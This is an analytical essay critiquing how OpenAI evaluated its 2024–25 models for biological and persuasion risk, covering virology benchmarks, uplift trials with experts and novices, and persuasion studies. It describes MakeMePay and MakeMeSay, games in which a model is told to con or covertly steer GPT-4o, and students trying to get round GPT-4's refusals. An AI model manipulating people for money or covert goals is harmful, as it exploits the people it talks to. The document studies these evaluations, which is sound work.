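The December card also included 350 virology questions from SecureBio, some or all of which required the model to interpret images. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o. It did not compare the models with human scores until January, when it said that all the models in its chart scored above SecureBio's average for humans.

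SecureBio's published version, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), followed in 2025. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions on the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge needed for practical work in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

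o1's 59% and the virologists' 22.1% are not directly comparable because the question formats differed. In OpenAI's version, a model chose one answer from a list. The format that SecureBio recommends gives four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no others. Someone guessing at random whether each statement was correct would, on average, succeed once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

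Comparisons with human experts also depend on the conditions the experts worked under. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used several tests in this format, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult any resource except AI models and colleagues. Excluding colleagues makes the comparison cleaner, but scientists usually ask a colleague when they are stuck. SecureBio also notes that experts often answer only a subset of the questions, so the human and model scores may not cover the same questions.

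Even with these reservations, recent models score far above human experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the 107 questions without images in a revised VCT. The best model scored 56.4%, while human experts scored 21.1%. The human figure would have to be badly wrong for experts to match the best model.

Reflection also used a newer SecureBio test on human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. SecureBio says a score of 31% is higher than the median expert's, and the experts answered questions suited to their own fields.

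Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models now also score above the human level on the original LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios, although they repeat their earlier caution about how well the human comparison was done. They describe multiple choice as a concession that made the original test easier to grade.

The replacement for Cloning Scenarios requires a complete plan, including the materials and every step, and a program checks whether the plan would work. Across the new collection, models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the old one. The new troubleshooting questions use longer protocols, some of them unpublished, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.

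Harder tests make it possible to compare models again, but they don't restore the reassurance that OpenAI sought in 2024. A test designed to challenge the best models in 2026 may well be harder than coaching a novice through a standard procedure, so a model that fails it could still be capable of such coaching. Easier tests were suitable for ruling out risk, but models now pass most of them.

### From a written answer to work in a laboratory

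A model that passes these tests may still be unable to help a novice. In a troubleshooting question, an expert has already noticed the important symptom and described it clearly. A beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or may report the wrong detail. The model would then be given a different and worse question than the one in the test.

A percentage score also doesn't show how errors add up over a long project. Suppose a novice runs into ten problems and the model gives the right fix 81% of the time, as the final o1-preview did on ProtocolQA. If the errors are independent, all ten answers will be right only about 12% of the time. A novice probably wouldn't spot the bad advice before acting on it, though an expert might.

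That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a novice can try again. A failed experiment provides new information, and the model can suggest something else. A real user can also ask follow-up questions, break a task into smaller parts and look things up, none of which a fixed exam allows. How much this helps depends on how much time and material each failure uses, and on whether the novice can carry out good advice. The written tests measured none of this.

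Reflection AI states that the VCT does not directly assess whether laboratory work succeeds or how much a model improves a user's results. OpenAI faced the same gap in evidence in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution. It acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

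## Studies with experts and novices on biological and nuclear risk

In 2024 OpenAI published two uplift trials, one of GPT-4 and one of GPT-4o, and both included non-experts. For o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, which it rated Medium for CBRN, it published only studies with experts.

### The trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI described its January 2024 trial of GPT-4 in much more detail than the later one. The 50 biology experts and 50 students worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would end up with a complete method. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

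On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. It didn't save either group any time, and innovation scores were low with or without it.

The experts seem to have gained more, but they had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version and lost time trying to get round its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% for the experts. OpenAI limited the unrestricted version to experts for security reasons, so the students' result is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with an unrestricted model. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

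None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. If it counted 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two groups), each difference would have needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people on each side, a trial has an 80% chance of meeting that cut-off only if the true difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

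The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger may be a much worse mistake in a safety test. Its headline conclusion was still that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit, and a trial this small can't establish one just by failing to find a significant difference. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought the conclusion might overstate the results.

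It's also hard to say whether 0.88 points is mild. Participants who missed an early step got no marks for the more advanced steps that followed, so an average could hide a few people who went from failure to near success. OpenAI looked for this by counting answers that scored at least 8, its threshold for increased concern. People with GPT-4 produced more such answers on almost every task, though again the difference wasn't significant. OpenAI said it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

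OpenAI corrected the main flaw in this design in the GPT-4o trial. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the company randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Comparing novices who had the research version with novices who had only the internet is close to what the definition of High requires, at least for written work. But OpenAI reported the outcome only as a chart of pass rates, without stating how many people took part, how uncertain the rates were or what result would have meant Medium. It explained the Low rating only by saying that GPT-4o did not advance the ability to create biological threats enough to reach the Medium threshold.

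So we can't tell how much uplift OpenAI was prepared to call Low. In its September results, experts compared GPT-4o's answers with good answers from experts who had used the internet, and judged GPT-4o's more accurate only about half the time. Given that result, OpenAI may have decided that a model that merely matches experts doesn't give them "meaningfully improved assistance", which is a reasonable reading of Medium. For a novice, though, an expert-quality answer could be a large improvement.

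### What the win rates measured

Those September comparisons were also OpenAI's clearest numerical evidence that o1-preview could help experts. OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare model and human answers to its long-form biorisk questions. It picked each human answer at random from the three highest-scoring answers by experts with internet access in its GPT-4o evaluations, and formatted it to control for style. The evaluators chose which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which was easier to carry out in a laboratory. They made 5,575 comparisons.

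| Model, before mitigation | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% | Low |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% | Medium |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% | Medium |

These win rates are the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred the model's answer, so 50% means the model and the experts did equally well. o1-preview had a clear lead, which is more impressive because it was compared with the best human answers OpenAI had. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better an answer is, or whether it would work. One answer would still win even if both contained a mistake that would ruin the experiment. The ease-of-execution figures are predictions by experts who read the procedures but didn't try them.

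The large number of comparisons makes the results look more precise than they are. Each of the five model versions had about 1,100 comparisons if OpenAI divided them evenly. If those were independent, the margin of error around 72% would be less than three points. But each evaluator judged many pairs, and the human answers came from a very small pool, so a weakness in a few answers could have affected hundreds of comparisons.

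OpenAI didn't publish the win rate it required for a Medium rating. Any cut-off for accuracy was probably between GPT-4o's 51.5% and o1-mini's 67.4%. The win rate for understanding can't have decided the rating, because o1-mini did worse on it than GPT-4o and was still rated higher.

OpenAI also did not say what win rate would point to a High rating. In December, it reported that o1 beat the experts 75% of the time on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution, this time with 46 evaluators. In January, it reported that o3-mini did better than o1 on all three measures. OpenAI still rated both models Medium.

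The comparisons didn't involve novices, so no win rate from them could show that a model was below High. They may even be evidence against that conclusion, because a student who handed in o1-preview's answers would have beaten the experts as often as o1-preview did. For written answers, the evidence that o1-preview could help experts was also evidence that it could help novices, at least once someone had given them the right question. OpenAI's case for Medium therefore depended on the difference between having a good procedure and being able to carry it out.

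### Experts who used the models for a week

OpenAI also gave six biology experts a week with the version of o1-preview that lacked safety training. They used it to answer the long-form questions and could ask it as many follow-up questions as they liked. OpenAI reported that all six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and said it sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. But the experts complained that it often invented citations and struggled with the details of extremely long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrower questions.

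Two of the experts said the model helped them organise results and gave more detail on technical protocols in layman's terms. That detail may be convenient for an expert, but a novice might need it to follow the protocol, so these comments are the closest the exercise comes to evidence about novices.

OpenAI listed the exercise as a test of how well experts perform with and without the model, but published only the experts' opinions. The exercise had no control group, so we don't know whether the model improved their answers. The experts may well have been right about the time they saved, but OpenAI could have checked by timing them, as it did with participants in the GPT-4 trial.

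The later cards have the same problem. In December, OpenAI reported almost the same survey results from six experts who used o1. In January, four of the seven experts who tried o3-mini said it sped up their searches and gave them information they wouldn't have found online, according to OpenAI. Compared with o1, a smaller share reported faster searches and a larger share reported new information, but with panels this small, one or two people's answers could explain either change.

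### Conversations that experts rated

In December, OpenAI added a more structured exercise in which specialists questioned a model without safety training and rated each conversation against the framework's levels.

The chemical and biological specialists came from Signature Science, an organisation that works on national security. They designed scenarios to test whether o1 could help create novel threats, the other way for a model to reach High. OpenAI reported that the specialists found no significant uplift in designing threats that were both new and feasible, although o1 could effectively bring together the published literature. This result is more relevant to High than the win rates, because the framework's definition refers to experts for novel threats and experts did the testing. OpenAI listed the same exercise in the o3-mini card but reported no result.

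| Model | Subject | Conversations | Low | Medium | First rated High, then lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Chemical and biological | 34 | 12 | 22 | None reported |
| o1 | Radiological and nuclear | 42 | 32 | 10 | 4 (included in the Low and Medium counts) |
| o3-mini | Radiological and nuclear | 123 | 61 | 54 | 8 (counted separately) |

Nine nuclear specialists tested o1 and ten tested o3-mini. OpenAI had them trained on the framework's risk levels and checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz. Other experts reviewed each conversation that a specialist rated High, and lowered all 12 of these ratings, four for o1 and eight for o3-mini.

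The reviewers may have been right. A specialist can mistake an impressive answer for a dangerous one, so a second opinion is sensible. But OpenAI described no similar review of conversations rated Low or Medium, so the process it described could correct false alarms but not missed dangers. Suppose ten conversations deserved a High rating and each expert would recognise this 70% of the time. The first experts would flag about seven, a second expert would confirm about five of those, and nobody would recheck the three that the first experts missed.

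OpenAI also didn't explain why the reviewers disagreed with the first ratings. It couldn't safely publish the conversations, but it could have given a general reason, for example that the information was already in textbooks.

The share of nuclear conversations rated Medium rose from 24% for o1 to at least 44% for o3-mini, even though OpenAI found that o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1 on its expert-level nuclear questions. A change in the panel of specialists could explain this. A member of OpenAI's national security team recruited the panel for o1, an outside company called Scale recruited the one for o3-mini, and each panel chose its own questions. The shares are also a poor measure of danger, because one conversation that gave High-level help would matter more than a hundred that didn't.

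Training the specialists on OpenAI's definitions probably made their ratings more consistent, but they still had to decide how much help counts as "meaningfully improved", because the framework doesn't define it. To apply the part of High that concerns novices, they also had to imagine what someone with basic training could do with an answer. An expert might overestimate this by forgetting how much practical skill a procedure takes, or underestimate it by not realizing that a simple explanation was what a beginner needed.

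### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI could have avoided much of this guesswork by watching novices work in a laboratory. In September 2024, it was developing a practical test with Los Alamos that might have provided this evidence, but it didn't mention the test in the biology sections of its December and January system cards.

In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues released a Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for which OpenAI had supplied access to o1. They thanked two people at OpenAI for technical help but didn't say whether this was the study OpenAI had planned.

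Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless task that takes about three days. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five people with o1 completed all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had completed the task. A laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without it.

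These numbers are too small to show much. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. The experimenters also gave hints to participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues described the results as consistent with uplift and said measuring it would require a larger study.

Their observations of how people used the models are more informative, because they revealed problems that would not show up in a written test with fixed questions and marked answers. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so detailed that they slowed people down.

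The pilot came too late to inform o1's rating, because OpenAI had released the model a year earlier. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that such studies take weeks to months and thought it impractical to run one for every new model. They suggested running a few large studies to find where uplift occurs, then building tests for those points that developers can repeat quickly.

### Larger trials with novices

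Soon afterwards, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's written tests, was one of the senior authors. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

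The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial was less informative than its size suggests.

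Other results favoured the group with AI. In cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

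Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a benefit much above 2.6-fold is unlikely.

The trial is also a reason to be careful with expert ratings of what novices can do. Before it began, subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a large AI advantage that didn't appear. This suggests that the experts who rated OpenAI's conversations could have made similar mistakes, which would have made the models look more dangerous than they were.

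Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers described novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose about 3.4 times.

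| Study | Work | Novices | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Three-day laboratory task, first attempt | 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology problems on a computer | 57 | About 5% | Over 17% |

The computer study has weaknesses. Only 47 participants were randomly assigned. The other ten, who had no science background, did all the multiple-choice and short-answer problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Some participants already had experience testing language models. But AI's effect was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts.

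On the remaining set, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and people with AI did no better than those without it. AI may therefore help novices partly by finding the right source. The models also often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so many novices evidently didn't get, or didn't trust, the best answers.

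### Could models replace hands-on skill?

The later trials support OpenAI's conclusion that its 2024 models didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats, but they give less support to the reason OpenAI gave, which was that the models could not replace hands-on skills.

The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had newer models than o1-preview, including OpenAI's o3, eight weeks of practice, and a laboratory equipped for them. They still completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. o1-preview therefore probably wouldn't have turned many beginners into competent virologists in 2024. It's harder to say whether it could have given them a smaller but still "meaningful" advantage, because the trial can't exclude a doubling of the success rate and OpenAI never specified how large an advantage would count as meaningful.

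More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to culture cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results count against OpenAI's reason, which assumes that a person either has practical skill or must get it from an expert. If a video can teach this kind of skill, a model doesn't need to be able to do lab work to help someone learn it.

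Some of the novices' failures also had little to do with hands-on skill. In the cloning task, the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models or specialised software could correct these errors of knowledge. OpenAI allowed for this kind of improvement in January, when it wrote that models could not "yet" replace hands-on skills.

The evidence since then hasn't settled how much the barrier for non-experts has changed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes practical skill and tacit knowledge as significant barriers for non-experts and calls the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks mixed. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, because people will get better at using the models and because software built around the models may help novices more than a chatbot did.

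## Persuasion experiments, rated arguments and simulated games

Persuasion is easier to test on people than biological uplift, because researchers can ask for someone's opinion, present an argument and ask again. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. For o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, it relied instead on people's ratings of written arguments and on games between two AI models.

### GPT-4o against professional writers

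GPT-4o's Medium rating came from an experiment in which OpenAI measured how much the model's articles and chatbots changed participants' opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the AI was not more persuasive overall but "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve". OpenAI called the rating "borderline medium" because this result only just crossed its Medium threshold.

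OpenAI didn't say what the threshold was or what it meant by "exceeded". Suppose it counted a case only when the AI's lead was statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level. If GPT-4o was really no better than the professionals, each comparison had a 5% chance of a false success. To find the chance of three or more in twelve independent comparisons, we subtract the chances of none, one and two from 1:

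1 − 0.95¹² − (12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹) − (66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.02

Luck would produce such a result only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4o probably did beat the professionals in some cases.

But OpenAI may have counted every case in which the AI's average was higher, however slightly. If so, two equally persuasive sides would each lead in about six of the twelve cases, and the AI would have a 98% chance of leading in at least three. Three wins would then suggest, if anything, that GPT-4o was a little less persuasive than the professionals.

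OpenAI treated the three cases as notable, so it probably meant something closer to statistical significance. Even then, 2% may be too low, because the comparisons might not have been independent. If OpenAI used the same human article in several of them, one weak article could have given the AI several wins.

The borderline rating is also odd because a model only has to match typical human writing to reach Medium. "Not more persuasive" could mean that GPT-4o matched professional writers overall or that it fell well short of them. If it matched them, it met the standard comfortably, but if it fell well short, three good results might justify a borderline rating.

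The chatbot comparison is harder to interpret because OpenAI compared the chatbots with articles, not human conversation partners. A chatbot could beat an article because conversation is more persuasive, even if the model argues no better than a professional. That would still matter to a campaign choosing between leaflets and chatbots, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o compares with an ordinary stranger, the framework's standard for conversation.

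### The voice study

OpenAI compared the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice with that of human speakers. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close contest. Some participants listened to an audio clip by GPT-4o or a person, and others had a conversation with either. OpenAI then measured the effect on their hypothetical party preferences.

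GPT-4o's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. A week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. After the second survey, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposing side to limit any lasting influence.

The Low rating for voice is reasonable if 65% of a human's effect is too little to count as "comparable", but OpenAI didn't say what percentage would count. It also reported no comparison with a low-quality article, the framework's standard for Low. The percentages don't show how much the human conversations changed people's preferences, so 65% of their effect could be trivial or important.

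The text study measured opinions on political topics, and the voice study measured party preferences, which are probably harder to change. The studies also used different human comparisons, so the two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech.

### How ChangeMyView produced a percentile

For o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI built a test from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion with their reasons, and others try to change the poster's mind. The poster awards a "delta" to replies that succeed.

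OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, and asked models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these ratings to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply was rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, which it called the model's percentile.

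Suppose three human replies are rated 1, 2 and 4, and two model replies are rated 3 and 5. Pairing each model reply with each human reply gives six pairs. The model reply rated 3 beats two human replies, and the one rated 5 beats all three. The model wins five of the six pairs, so its percentile is 83. The safety-trained o1-preview scored 81.8.

The percentile depends on which human replies OpenAI chose. It described them as persuasive, so they were probably better than the forum's average reply, which makes the models' scores more impressive. The much older GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, already level with the human replies. On this evidence, OpenAI's models had reached Medium for persuasion well before the company published its first scorecard.

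The percentile also doesn't measure how much more persuasive one reply is than another. The model would score 100 if evaluators gave every human reply a 3 and every AI reply a 4, or if they gave every human reply a 1 and every AI reply a 5. So even a score above 95, which OpenAI would have called clearly superhuman, could come from a small but consistent advantage.

Small differences between the models' percentiles could be due to chance. If OpenAI divided the 3,000 ratings evenly among the six model versions and the human replies, each percentile has a margin of error of about three points, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o, at 78.1, and the trained o1-preview.

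A more basic weakness is that OpenAI didn't test whether the models could change anyone's mind. On the forum that supplied its material, a delta records that someone who held an opinion has changed it. OpenAI's evaluators only judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and they may have agreed with it from the start.

### Paired political messages

OpenAI also asked people to imagine seeing two short political messages on social media, each written by a different model, and choose the more persuasive one. Both messages came from the same prompt and supported the same side, which made the comparison fairer. OpenAI prompted the models to use strategies such as sarcasm, disparagement and logical argument.

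| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | Messages preferred to GPT-4o's | MakeMePay: games with a payment | MakeMePay: share of money obtained | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | Baseline | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| o1-mini, before mitigation | 68.4 | 48.3% | 14.8% | 2.1% | 48.1% |
| o1-mini, after mitigation | 69.5 | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.9% |
| o1-preview, before mitigation | 75.7 | 48.8% | 25.8% | 4.6% | 49.8% |
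| o1-preview, after mitigation | 81.8 | 53.9% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 49.0% |

The trained o1-preview did best on both tests of writing, followed by GPT-4o and the untrained o1-preview. OpenAI considered this agreement a sign that the tests were robust. But both tests seem to measure how persuasive a reader finds a short text. If such judgements are a poor guide to whether opinions change, the tests would share that flaw and still agree.

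Results changed little with the later models. In January, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles on ChangeMyView. In 53.3% of comparisons, people preferred political messages written by o1 before safety mitigations to those written by GPT-4o. o3-mini's messages did worse than those from the latest version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave almost the same reason for rating o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini Medium: their arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, but they did not outperform "top human writers".

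### Games against GPT-4o

OpenAI used two games to test manipulation. It labelled both "contextual", which suggests that they informed its judgement without determining the level.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target. OpenAI told the con artist to manipulate the target into paying, and the target that it had just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each con artist. It recorded how often the target paid and how much of the possible $100,000 the con artist obtained.

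In MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get GPT-4o to say it in conversation. The model loses if GPT-4o can identify the codeword afterwards, so it has to steer the conversation subtly. The untrained o1-preview won 49.8% of its games, compared with 26.2% for GPT-4o.

o3-mini, which was no better than GPT-4o at writing political messages, was much better at both games. Without safety training, it received a payment in 79% of MakeMePay games and won 73% of MakeMeSay games. If persuasion means success in these games, OpenAI's models became far more persuasive between September and January. If it means writing that people find convincing, they barely improved. OpenAI kept the rating at Medium and explained it in terms of writing.

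In MakeMePay, o3-mini received payments three times as often as the version of o1-preview without safety training, but it obtained only about twice the share of available funds (9% versus 4.6%) because the average payment fell from about $18 to $11. GPT-4o's very low score as a con artist may also be misleading, because OpenAI attributed the safety-trained models' lower scores mainly to refusals and didn't say that GPT-4o had played without safety training.

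We also don't know how well success against GPT-4o predicts success against a person. GPT-4o had no real money to lose and may have treated the conversation as a story in which the target is supposed to pay. The test could overstate a model's ability to con people if the model exploited this habit, or understate it because people who are lonely or frightened might be easier to con than GPT-4o. OpenAI could have checked by having some people play the target, but it reported no such test.

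MakeMeSay gives a cleaner comparison of ability between models than MakeMePay, although the ability it tests is further from any real harm. OpenAI's policies don't forbid a word game, so the models had little reason to refuse, and the two versions of o1-preview scored almost the same.

### Which results bear on Medium and High

| What the test measures | OpenAI's tests | Relevance to Medium | Relevance to High |
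|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in people's own opinions | GPT-4o text and voice studies | Direct | Partial: they lacked a suitable human comparison |
| How persuasive people think a text is | ChangeMyView and paired political messages | Indirect | Weak |
| Success against another AI model | MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Unclear without human players | Unclear without human players |

The 2023 framework concerns the risk of models "convincing people to change their beliefs" or act on them, so the most direct test is to measure people's opinions or actions. Ratings are a weaker substitute. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, warns that people can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position. The games have some relevance because OpenAI included deception and social engineering in the persuasion category. However, it defined the risk levels relative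 to human persuasiveness, and the games had no human players.

For the High threshold, OpenAI in practice replaced the framework's "country-wide change agent" with "top human writers". Someone who changes a country's politics may be a mediocre writer, but usually has an audience, allies and years to repeat a message. A skilled writer may have none of these. A model's failure to beat the best replies on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that it is below High.

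OpenAI had imagined more realistic tests in 2023. Its sample scorecard gave invented results for tests involving long-term conversations with a digital "friend", donations to charity, phishing emails to employees and attempts to persuade staff to copy a model's weights. Most of these tests would require people to act as well as give an opinion. OpenAI reported no such test for the o-series models.

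### What later experiments found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for up to ten turns, then rated it again. A version of GPT-4o from 6 August 2024, two days before OpenAI published its scorecard, moved opinions by an average of 8.6 points compared with a control group.

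GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. OpenAI's writing tests for the o-series used single replies and short messages, so they didn't measure persuasion in conversation.

The effects of GPT-4o's conversations also lasted longer than OpenAI's voice study would suggest, with 36% to 42% of the effect remaining after a month. The topic could explain the difference, since opinions on one policy may be less settled than party loyalty.

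Hackenburg and colleagues also examined post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. In a direct comparison, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, although the two were thought to be the same size. They estimated that using ten times more computing power in initial training would add only about 1.6 points. OpenAI's August rating was therefore not a reliable guide to the GPT-4o that people used the following spring.

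Outsiders can make similar gains with models they control, and a developer's refusals can't prevent those models from persuading people. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August GPT-4o.

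Personalization mattered much less. Giving models information about a participant, such as their views, age or party, added an average of 0.43 points and never more than one point. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. OpenAI reported no test with such profiles. If the larger study is right, leaving them out made little difference compared with leaving out conversation.

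None of this shows whether AI is more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that by comparing newer models with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and canvassers who worked for a UK fundraising firm.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
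|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The best human debaters could win up to £1,000, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance. For the second round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their own past conversations, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

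The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false.

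*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that all four of its models were more persuasive than people on immigration. But the human comparison was a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical AI conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. As in OpenAI's text study, this difference in format may explain part of the gap.

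### From opinions to actions

A further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion changes what people do, as well as what they think. Participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. The canvassers were a fairly strong human comparison, because their firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

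*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reported that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found that providing information made the models better at changing attitudes, but it found no evidence that this made them better at changing behaviour. An experiment that measures opinions may therefore misidentify the most dangerous model or strategy.

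GPT-4o's 1.1% success rate in MakeMePay would have been a poor guide to such results. People's willingness to part with real money depends on the cause and the conversation, and a game against GPT-4o doesn't test how a person responds to either. The comparison is limited, though, because giving to a charity is very different from paying a con artist, and the fundraising AI was much newer.

### Did the 2024 tests understate the risk?

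OpenAI's tests probably understated how far its models could change the opinions of people who were paying attention. The August 2024 GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points in the 2025 experiments, while ordinary people moved them by 4.7 in the 2026 experiments. The topics and participants differed, so the comparison is imprecise. The standard for Medium is a typical person's persuasiveness, so the results still suggest that GPT-4o was well above the rating's lower edge in text conversations.

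The case for a higher voice rating is weaker. An AI can't speak hundreds of words in a second, so in speech it loses much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found in text. OpenAI's lower figures for voice fit this explanation.

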